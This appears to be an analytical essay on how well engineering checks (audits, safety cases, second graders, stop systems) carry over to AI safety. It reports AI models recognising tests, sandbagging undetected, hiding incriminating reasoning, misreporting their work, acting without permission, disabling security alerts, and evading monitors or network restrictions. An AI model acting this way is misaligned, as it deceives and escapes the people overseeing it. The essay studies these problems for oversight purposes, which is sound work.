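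The replay doesn't fully settle the matter, because it was also a test and its target was no longer at risk. But a model that can reason its way to the conclusion that a real person is simulated is dangerous, whether or not the conclusion is sincere. Anthropic said that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately.

In these incidents, the point of commitment for the outside organisations came when somebody first gave the model tools and a connection, possibly months before any release. OpenAI now requires its most capable models to pass a behaviour check before its own staff can use them.

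### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. O'Brien explains in *Evaluation Awareness* that a model could behave better than usual during a test, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which is known as sandbagging. A language model can work out that it is being tested from the text it is given, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to recognise a test.

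Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers and counting how often it mentions a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that the share of reasoning mentioning a test had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run meant to discourage covert misbehaviour. Some of the improvement in behaviour might therefore have come from the model noticing tests more often.

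Models can also become aware of grading and oversight when nobody is training them for good behaviour. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this awareness has already influenced the results of behaviour tests. According to OpenAI, which published the work, reasoning about grading and oversight increased while the models were learning to be more capable.

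Signs of evaluation awareness have both fallen and risen across later models. Forkast reports that Apollo found GPT-5.6 Sol voicing awareness of being tested in 16% of samples, down from 43% for an earlier version of GPT-5.5. The drop may mean only that the model mentions its suspicions less often. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told GPT-6 Astra to underperform on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

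*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six AI models responded to warnings during long test tasks with how models responded in similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Infobae reports that the models mentioned a test in their written reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

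All six models followed warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. This differs from the Volkswagen case, in which the cars performed better in tests than on the road.

The explanation seems to be that the models often guessed the wrong purpose. Some took the exercise for a test of prompt injection, in which somebody hides malicious instructions in material that the model reads. A model that suspects this may treat a genuine warning as a trick and ignore it. The results differed greatly according to what the model believed:

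| What the model thought the test was about | Warnings respected |
|---|---|
| Respecting warnings (correct) | 61.3% |
| Resisting malicious instructions (wrong) | 22.8% |
| All attempts | 46.1% |

These figures alone don't show that the guess caused the behaviour, so Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose substantially raised its score, and telling it the wrong purpose lowered the score.

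A model's score can therefore change even if its underlying behaviour doesn't. Suppose a model guesses the correct purpose 70% of the time and the wrong one 30%. With the success rates in the table, it would score

0.7 × 61.3 + 0.3 × 22.8 ≈ 49.8%

If a small change in wording reversed those shares, the score would fall to about 34.4%. The developer might conclude that the latest training had made the model less safe, when only the test had become more confusing.

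The study covers one test and six models, and the test cases only approximately match real ones. Some of the gap could exist because the test cases are harder. OpenAI found that models with better test scores tended to do better in real use, so the test still helps to compare models. It is much weaker evidence of how often a model will ignore a warning in real use, and the developer can't assume that the true figure is better or worse than the test result.

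### What the tests caught

Internal tests stopped at least one major release in 2026. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled it, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model wasn't reliable enough to release.

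The decision was costly because the model would have sold, and it is good evidence that a bad test result can stop a launch. It is harder to say how much harm the decision prevented. If the model misunderstood the tests, as the six in Hsu and Arnesen's study often did, it might have behaved better or worse with customers than it did in testing. Nobody can make that comparison because OpenAI never released the model.

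OpenAI has also caught problems after testing but before release, when its own staff used a model. In one case, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include the security alerts and switched them off. OpenAI says it paused internal use of a different model, built for long tasks, after several incidents. The company turned the failures into new tests and found that models that improved on those tests also behaved more safely in real use. Tests made from real failures seem to predict behavior in real use well, but they can only be written after the failures happen.

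These examples can't be used to calculate a detection rate, because nobody knows how many serious faults the tests missed. The published cases also aren't a representative sample, because some faults are easier to notice than others and companies may not disclose the ones they fix before launch. Millions of users could notice a flattering chatbot within days, but Anthropic learned of its three break-ins only by searching its records, and Google disclosed its own after a newspaper asked.

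Researchers can measure a detection rate for faults they plant, as Panko did with spreadsheets. According to Business Standard, OpenAI has tested its monitoring systems on recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by agents to evade or disable the monitors. Such tests can measure a detection rate only for incidents that OpenAI already knew about or could imagine.

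## Which engineering checks carry over to AI systems and which do not

AI companies have adopted several engineering practices besides planting known faults, mostly voluntarily. Practices that rely on an accepted theory of how a design behaves carry over least well, because nobody can calculate an AI model's safe limits the way a naval architect calculates a ship's stability.

### Outside assessors and what they can see

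The nearest counterpart to a bridge's independent checker is an outside auditor who can examine a company's unpublished models and records. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of audit for the most capable models:

| Level | Length | What auditors see | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | One system, through a software connection, and a few internal documents | Undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
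| 2 | Months | Several systems, test logs, safety documents, staff | Problems in areas they didn't sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Years | The inside of every model, training data, decisions as managers make them | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million a year |
| 4 | Continuous | All of this plus the hardware, with surprise inspections | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million a year |

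They recommend level 1 for every developer of leading models, and level 2 soon for the most advanced. As of January 2026, a few assessments had reached level 1, and levels 3 and 4 weren't yet feasible. The cost figures are rough estimates. At level 1, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value, as the Japanese examiners did with Aneha's printouts. At level 2, they rerun some of the company's tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers get.

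Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to look at the whole company, because an audit can be right about a public chatbot and miss an internal version with wider permissions.

On 12 September 2026 Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with the access of an employee, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Anthropic had done much of this by 15 October, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can black out narrowly defined passages, and METR can object in public. Other evaluators work under tighter terms. SecureBio, for example,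 a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing one chapter of a risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November, is narrower. According to thezvi, Apollo has a team of six for four months. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. In the same report, OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to meet staff who aren't on the approved list.

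Informal access matters more for assessors than it may seem. Perkin-Elmer's staff apparently never formally raised their worries about the Hubble mirror outside their division, so an assessor limited to approved documents and people would probably not have heard about them.

Both companies choose their own assessors, which weakens the assessors' commercial independence. Anthropic requires evaluators to have no stake in the company and no financial dependence on it, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. That helps, but a company can still decide not to invite a critical assessor back. The small number of evaluators is another limit. Anthropic compares its six evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level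 access to assess AI risks*, that banks get whole teams of examiners and that six people can't audit an AI lab. Krell may have an interest in more auditing because of his firm's business, but six people can't read everything.

Outside assessors can already find one important kind of error, a conclusion that goes further than its evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI speeding up AI research, and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model. METR thought the survey provided little information about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions, among other problems.

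Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Their value will depend on how much access auditors have, since an audit at level 1 could miss an internal model altogether.

### Checking the inputs

An engineer checking a bridge design traces inputs such as the deck's weight to their source, in this case the supplier's data sheet. For an AI model, the inputs to check include the training data, the test questions and the settings of the model under test. Developers do most of this checking themselves. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines recommend that both AI agents and people clean up training tasks so that a model doesn't earn rewards by exploiting badly written ones.

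Checks like these can find faulty test questions, such as those in SWE-bench Verified. They're much less useful for showing how a faulty input affects the result. The footbridge's checker could calculate which inputs mattered most, but nobody can calculate how much a batch of training examples that reward flattery will change a model's behavior.

Some inputs are also too large to clean completely. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, give the example of a model that can help with chemical or nuclear weapons because its training text covers those subjects. The developer can't remove all of that material from so much text, and has to add other protections later.

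### A second route, and graders that share errors

An engineer who doubts a computer's figure for a beam can work out wL²/8 by hand. AI assessors have no such formula, so they combine different kinds of evidence. Apollo will examine four claims about OpenAI's models:

- Training didn't encourage them to subvert safeguards.
- Demanding tests don't provoke them into it.
- They haven't tried it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
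- If a model reasoned its way towards subversion, that reasoning would be detectable.

The second and third claims depend on the fourth. If a model can hide its reasoning, a clean test and a clean record of internal use are both weaker evidence than they seem. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's researchers will study what happens inside the models during training. That is closer to an independent check because it doesn't rely on what the model writes, though nobody can yet reliably read a model's intentions from its internal numbers.

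The records are too long for people to read, so developers use other AI models as graders and monitors. A monitor watches all of OpenAI's frontier training runs, and the company says a monitor caught a model contacting an outside chatbot in September (The Insider, *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*). So this check can find real violations, but one success doesn't show what share of them it catches.

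Adding a second grader may also not help much, because it may miss the same violations as the first, just as Knight and Leveson's separately written programs failed on the same inputs.

Researchers have measured such overlap, though on models older than today's. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves.

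Neither result measures the share of dangerous behaviour that two monitors would both miss. A developer could estimate that share by planting violations in a set of records and counting how many every grader misses, including a human sample. Using a grader from another company seems worthwhile, but the 2025 results suggest it removes only part of the problem.

OpenAI's guidelines include one precaution against training a model to satisfy its monitors. Under the guidelines, the automated graders that score a model in training shouldn't have access to its step-by-step reasoning. Otherwise, the model could earn rewards for reasoning that merely looks innocent, and a monitor that reads the reasoning could miss a problem.

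### Predicting the result of a test

AISI wrote down a prediction before it tested models on its Zero Energy network, and the prediction was wrong. The error was informative, like the extra stretch in the footbridge's rods. But the engineers could trace the stretch to its cause by measuring a rod, which was 2 millimetres too thin. AISI couldn't trace its error to a particular faulty assumption in the same way, because its prediction was a judgement.

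The best candidate for a calculated quantity is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Split a text into n pieces, and let p₁, p₂ and so on be the probabilities that the model gave to the pieces that actually came next. Then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n)

Lower perplexity is better, and a model that gives every correct piece a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, the same as a random choice among four equally likely options.

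On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed using perplexity and other evaluations to set industry-wide capability thresholds. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before building models beyond each threshold, and the first would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour (News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026)). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that outsiders can't verify the values OpenAI has published because they come from its own internal code.

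Even a perfectly measured perplexity would indicate roughly how capable a model is, but not whether it will stop when instructed. Similarly, a ship's displacement gives its weight but not its initial stability, which is measured by its metacentric height (GM).

A prediction can also come true for the wrong reason if the model recognises the test. OpenAI's guidelines recommend tracking how often models do this and setting a threshold that blocks further progress, but tracking misses any recognition that monitors can't detect. At level 2 of Brundage and colleagues' scheme, auditors would also look inside the model for signs that it was underperforming on purpose.

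### Changes after the check

Change control carries over better than most of these practices. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before it reaches customers, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Outside checks can also follow a change, as in one small example from METR (2026). In February, METR read an unredacted version of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and it reviewed the report again after Anthropic revised it.

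Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because a developer may connect a new tool or relax a filter without changing the model. They propose listing the assumptions behind every finding and having the finding expire automatically when any of them stops being true.

When a bridge designer makes a rod thinner, they can list the calculations that the change affects. Nobody can draw up such a list for a round of training, because it adjusts numbers that the model uses for everything, so the developer has to repeat all the tests. Computers can run thousands of them overnight, which makes a full recheck far easier than it is for a bridge. But repeating the tests won't reveal a change that none of them measures, as OpenAI found when a GPT-4o update made the model more flattering.

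Companies that build on somebody else's model have a harder problem, because the supplier may update the model without notice (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*). It is as if a workshop replaced the footbridge's rods after the checker had signed, without telling the checker.

### Who can stop the work

An AI model can do harm during training or internal use, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed, so somebody has to be able to stop the work long before release.

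After that break-in, OpenAI paused some research uses of its most advanced models. It says that meeting stricter security standards brought "great cost and delays". After the September incident, it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

The Insider describes a system called Control Room that OpenAI has since built. Each research job needs authorization from Control Room before the model produces a response. If a person or a monitor orders a stop, the model stops generating output within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself fails, it blocks every request from research on the most advanced models. Building sites have no equivalent, because nobody can halt a collapse once it begins. However, 35 seconds is a long time for software, and OpenAI says it wants to reduce the delay to zero.

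All of this leaves the decision with the company. Under OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, the role of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, would be to evaluate the most capable models and recommend protections, but "not to approve or block deployments" (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*). The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) sees the same weakness in a proposed US framework. CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but couldn't block them, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline.

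A UK highway authority can refuse to accept a bridge's design, but an AI assessor can usually only publish an objection, and some need the company's permission even for that. Publicity may change a company's decision, but an assessor who finds a serious fault the day before an AI system's launch would usually have no power to stop it, much like the engineers who objected to launching *Challenger*.

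The companies reasonably worry that if they stop alone, less careful rivals will overtake them. OpenAI gives this as a reason for common standards, and in September it asked Congress to require testing standards and independent assessments, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

### How a safety case works

A safety case combines the results of these checks into a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. Lee and colleagues divide a safety case into claims, evidence, and arguments for why the evidence supports the claims.

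Suppose a hotel wants an AI agent to answer guests' emails and issue refunds. The manager claims that the agent can't refund a guest more than €200 without approval. The case might give two arguments:

- The payment system enforces the limit, whatever the agent decides. As evidence, the system refused all 500 test refunds above €200.
- The agent can't use the manager's account. As evidence, logging in requires a code from the manager's phone.

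A reviewer then asks whether the agent could send the same guest five refunds of €199. Neither argument rules that out, so the hotel limits the total it refunds to each guest and tests again. The case also has to state its conditions, because it no longer holds if someone connects the agent to a second payment system.

The argument connecting the evidence to a claim matters as much as the evidence. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template that uses test results as direct support for the claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. Even if a model fails a hundred hacking tasks, somebody still has to explain why those tasks cover what an attacker would try.

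The hotel can easily argue that the refund limit will hold, because the limit doesn't depend on the model's good behaviour. If the hotel claimed that the agent would never lie to a guest, only tests could support the claim. Even the refund argument gets weaker if the agent is good enough at hacking to break into the payment system. So safety cases are strongest where ordinary software stands between a fairly weak model and the harm, but developers need them most for powerful models.

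### The danger of arguing for a decision already taken

In 2006 a fire destroyed a British Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official Nimrod Review (2009), found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe after some 30 years of service and had treated the work largely as paperwork. A proper study could have found the dangerous design that probably caused the fire.

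Nancy Leveson argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She thought they should try to show that it is unsafe instead. People writing a safety case at an AI company face the same temptation, because they know the launch date and finding a problem could delay it.

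Feakins and colleagues call the result "paper safety" and accept that AI safety cases could lead to it. They also discuss a critic, Greenblatt, who thinks that writing such cases harms developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that these complaints apply to a safety case written at the end. In their view, engineers should start the safety case when they start the design and maintain it until the system goes out of use, listing the hazards, removing those they can, reducing the others, and recording who accepted the remaining risk. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its design, and the final tests are only one part of the argument for its safety.

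One example starts with the goal that a model doesn't lead to a catastrophe. It covers two hazards, a model that deceives its developers and one that can help with weapons of mass destruction. For each hazard, the developer has to give evidence of controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

This answers part of the objection, because a hazard list written before training makes it harder to leave out an awkward hazard later. But the developer still writes the case, and taking three years over it instead of three weeks doesn't stop people from looking for reassuring evidence. Addressing Leveson's concern also requires someone whose job is to find flaws in the argument and who loses nothing by finding them. Embedded assessors could do that job if they had enough access.

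The comparison with engines also falls short because engine designers know fairly well which decisions make an engine safer, while AI developers often find out only by testing the finished model. A fix can also cause a new fault. Feakins and colleagues themselves mention that training on human preferences, which can make a model refuse harmful requests, can also make it more sycophantic.

### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

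*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy. OpenAI took up the idea on 28 September 2026, eight days after one of its models got past its network restrictions during training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that "structured safety documentation" should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is the stage in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for doing them well.

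This is less than a requirement for safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that it can make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because each increase in capability brings new kinds of complexity. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and incident investigation, but not deployment. For instance, they ask for records that nobody can alter and for alarms that alert a person on call and pause the run automatically.

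By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases, and any research job in which a model acted as an agent needed an approved safety justification. The approval is internal. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review risk decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. METR will add some outside scrutiny by assessing alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run.

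If OpenAI delayed a run because its safety case wasn't convincing, that would be better evidence that these documents aren't just paperwork. The pauses in July and September both followed incidents, so they don't count.

### Whether the comparison with engineering misleads

Lee and colleagues give the fullest list of reasons to doubt that engineering methods suit AI systems. Engineers write a specification and build to it, while developers discover what a model can do after training it. Engineers can usually say what the correct result of a test is, but testers often have to compare a model with a human expert or an older system that nobody certified. A certified design also stays the same until someone changes it on purpose. Engineering terms can create false confidence if people forget these differences. A reader who sees "safety case" on a document may imagine the calculations behind a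 nuclear plant, when the document contains test scores and a plausible argument.

Lee and colleagues nevertheless keep safety cases and adapt them, because the method makes people write down exactly what they are claiming, compared with what, and on what evidence. Feakins and colleagues blame many of the weaknesses on AI researchers who borrowed the name but left out much of the practice. They argue that if the AI version lacks the parts that made safety cases useful, the success of safety cases in other industries is no reason to trust it.

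Each group is probably right about some practices. Tracing an input, repeating tests after a change, hiring an outsider to challenge the argument and giving somebody the power to stop a project don't require a theory of how models work, so AI companies have little excuse for doing them less thoroughly than bridge builders do. Checking a result by a second method and calculating a prediction do require such a theory. Nobody can currently show that a second AI grader is an independent check or that a perplexity threshold is a safe limit.
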